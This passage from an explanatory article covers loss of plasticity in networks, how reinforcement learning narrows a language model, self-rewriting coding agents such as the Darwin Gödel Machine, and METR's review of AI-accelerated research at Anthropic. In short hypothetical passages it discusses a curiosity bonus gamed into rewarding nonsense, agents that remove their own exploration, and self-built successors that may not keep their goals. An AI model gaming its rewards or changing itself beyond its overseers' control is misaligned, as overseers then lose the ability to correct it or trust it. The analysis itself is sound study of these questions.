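Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at that step.

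The algorithm needs to replace very few units. In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. The algorithm also kept networks learning through 5,000 pairs of photographs. The robot kept improving for all 50 million steps of its experiment when the researchers combined the algorithm with a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty alone worked well on the photographs, but it made the robot's weights so small that the robot couldn't commit to a good way of walking.

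The remedy may be bad for rarely used skills. The running average covers only the recent past, so if a unit stays inactive for 500 updates, its estimated usefulness falls to less than 1% of what it was. A unit that matters only for some unusual task could look useless, and the algorithm might replace it. These experiments could not reveal such a loss, because the researchers either scored the network on its newest task or let it keep practising the old ones. A network may therefore have to lose some of its old skills in order to keep learning new ones, much as the research agent that designs battery materials deleted skills it could relearn.

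### Are larger networks immune?

Language models lose plasticity too, as Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, to predict text in eight languages. They trained each model on one language for 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on the next, and repeated the cycle after the eighth. At the end of each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese was always new to the original.

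Practice in other languages at first made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually every model began to get worse. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, and a model with 83 million weights declined after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where each decline began:

number of tasks before the decline = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

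P is the number of weights, and one task is 5 billion tokens of one language. Doubling P postpones the decline by only about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. However, the prediction is extrapolated from much smaller models, and the effect they measured was fairly small.

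The three smallest models also declined when the researchers trained them on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages weren't the only cause. The researchers found no single change inside the networks that explained the decline. Dormant units became more common in some models, but not in the 12-million-weight model after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

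All these models were trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights similar to the one that protected Dohare and colleagues' photograph classifiers. A stronger penalty may help. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) as evidence that it makes language models more adaptable, although the models do worse at their original training task. A developer who chose the strength of the penalty based only on present performance would therefore leave the model less able to learn. An agent that adjusted its own training could make the same mistake.

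Released language models mostly avoid the problem because their developers freeze the weights. Dohare and colleagues note that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch. An agent that did this to itself would in effect be building a successor and would face the danger Salib describes, because the new network might not learn the old one's goals.

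### Does reinforcement learning narrow a language model?

A system can also keep learning while relying on fewer and fewer methods. Developers often give a language model math or programming problems, let it try each one several times, and use a program to check its answers. Training then makes successful lines of reasoning more likely.

Suppose a model has four methods for solving a problem and uses each a quarter of the time, so its choice of method has an entropy of 2 bits. If one method succeeds more often, training might raise its share to 97% and leave the others with 1% each, which reduces the entropy to 0.24 bits. The model then succeeds more often on its first attempt, but it rarely tries anything else when that method fails.

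Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The following invented figures, for a test with two problems, show how training can improve pass@1 and damage pass@256:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
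|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared several families of language models before and after training of this kind, and reported a similar pattern. The training made models more likely to use good lines of reasoning that the originals could already produce. But the trained models could not solve some problems that the originals could solve given enough attempts.

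A high pass@256 can overstate what a model understands. If a problem has a short answer that the model guesses correctly 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the problems that models stop solving after training may therefore be ones they had solved only by lucky guesses. This matters less for problems that require a long proof or a working program, which are harder to guess.

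*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that narrowing isn't inevitable. It accepts that the usual training often redistributes probability among answers that a model can already give, and proposes a different procedure:

1. It uses repeated attempts to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability.
2. A teacher gives the model guidance on those problems and on harder ones.
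3. Reinforcement learning then makes the new lines of reasoning more reliable.

This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because one mainly tested models that learned from their own attempts, while the other added outside help. As in the experiment with Mentee, the learner benefited from something it didn't have to discover for itself. The result is good evidence that training can broaden a model, but weaker evidence that a model can become broader without outside help.

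A curiosity bonus might make outside help less necessary by rewarding a model for unusual answers, but designers would have to choose its formula carefully. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus is 0.2 points for each bit of improbability. A nonsense string that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing has 10 bits of improbability, so it earns 2 points, more than a common correct answer. The model could then learn to produce nonsense, much as the agents kept watching the noisy television.

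Designers could give the bonus only for correct answers. In the example with four methods, a correct answer using a 1% method would earn about 1.3 points in addition to the point for being correct, while one using the 97% method would earn almost nothing extra. This would help keep the rarer methods in use. But the model would never receive a bonus on a problem it never solved, so the bonus would give it no added incentive to search for a method it lacked.

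### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some experimental systems change their own programs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. It works on coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite this program but not the language model. The loop has five steps:

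1. A search program starts an archive that contains a single coding agent.
2. It selects one agent from the archive as a parent.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, which determine its score.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, the search program adds it to the archive. Otherwise the search program discards it.

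The archive lets the system build on changes that don't help immediately. Suppose an agent that solves 30% of the tasks produces a new agent that solves only 28% but has a better tool for searching code. A later agent then uses that tool to reach 40%. A system that kept only its best agent would have thrown the tool away.

The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. It also did better than two restricted versions. One had no archive and always built on its latest agent. In the other, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding couldn't lead to better modifications. Both exploration and self-improvement therefore contributed to the gains.

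Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that can rewrite itself may remove its own exploration. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't remove its exploration because its designers made the archive and the selection of parents unchangeable. The tasks also stayed the same, so no agent could choose a different goal. The experiment shows that continued exploration can be useful to a self-modifying system, but it didn't test whether agents would keep exploring if they could stop.

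The rule for entering the archive protects only one general ability, editing code. If an agent deleted its instructions for writing clear explanations, and no test required an explanation, its score would stay the same. An agent that had to pass a wider set of tests would be less likely to lose such skills, but somebody would have to decide which skills to test.

Later systems have made more of this process adjustable or changed how it selects agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents partly by how well their descendants perform. Suppose one agent scores 45% and its descendants average 44%, while another scores 40% and its descendants average 52%. A search based only on each agent's own score would build on the first, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose the second. This favours agents that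 can still improve, though only at the tasks in the test.

Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that they have brought gains in more than one field. Such systems are closer to the agents in the theory. Like the research agent, they could replace a general learning method with one that suits only their current tasks.

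### How far do AI systems direct their own development?

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

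Human researchers remained in control, and much of the benefit came from their use of AI as an assistant. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, much more than the measured acceleration. The estimate came from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of how fast the research was moving.

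Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

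There is some disagreement about how close Anthropic is to a limit it set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reads the public version as showing that AI has already doubled the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

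None of these findings shows that the models are becoming more general. Progress on benchmarks could speed up even if the gains are concentrated in programming and other work that a computer can easily check. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate of the acceleration applies to the kinds of tasks that researchers can easily measure.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index, published by Anthropic in September 2026, that rates AI involvement in the company's AI research and development from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none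 of the work the company measured had reached AL5.

Claude models produced the ratings of Claude's own role, so the index will be too high if they overestimate it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

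Anthropic's agents still depend heavily on people from moment to moment. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the company's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Agents did more work between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, but the share of interactive sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10% to 22%.

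According to Mint, a system at AL5 would identify its own problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Curiosity and prudence would matter much more at that level, because the system would choose what to investigate and which risks to take. At AL4, a person still chooses the problem, so a system can help with research in many fields without any motive to seek out a new one.
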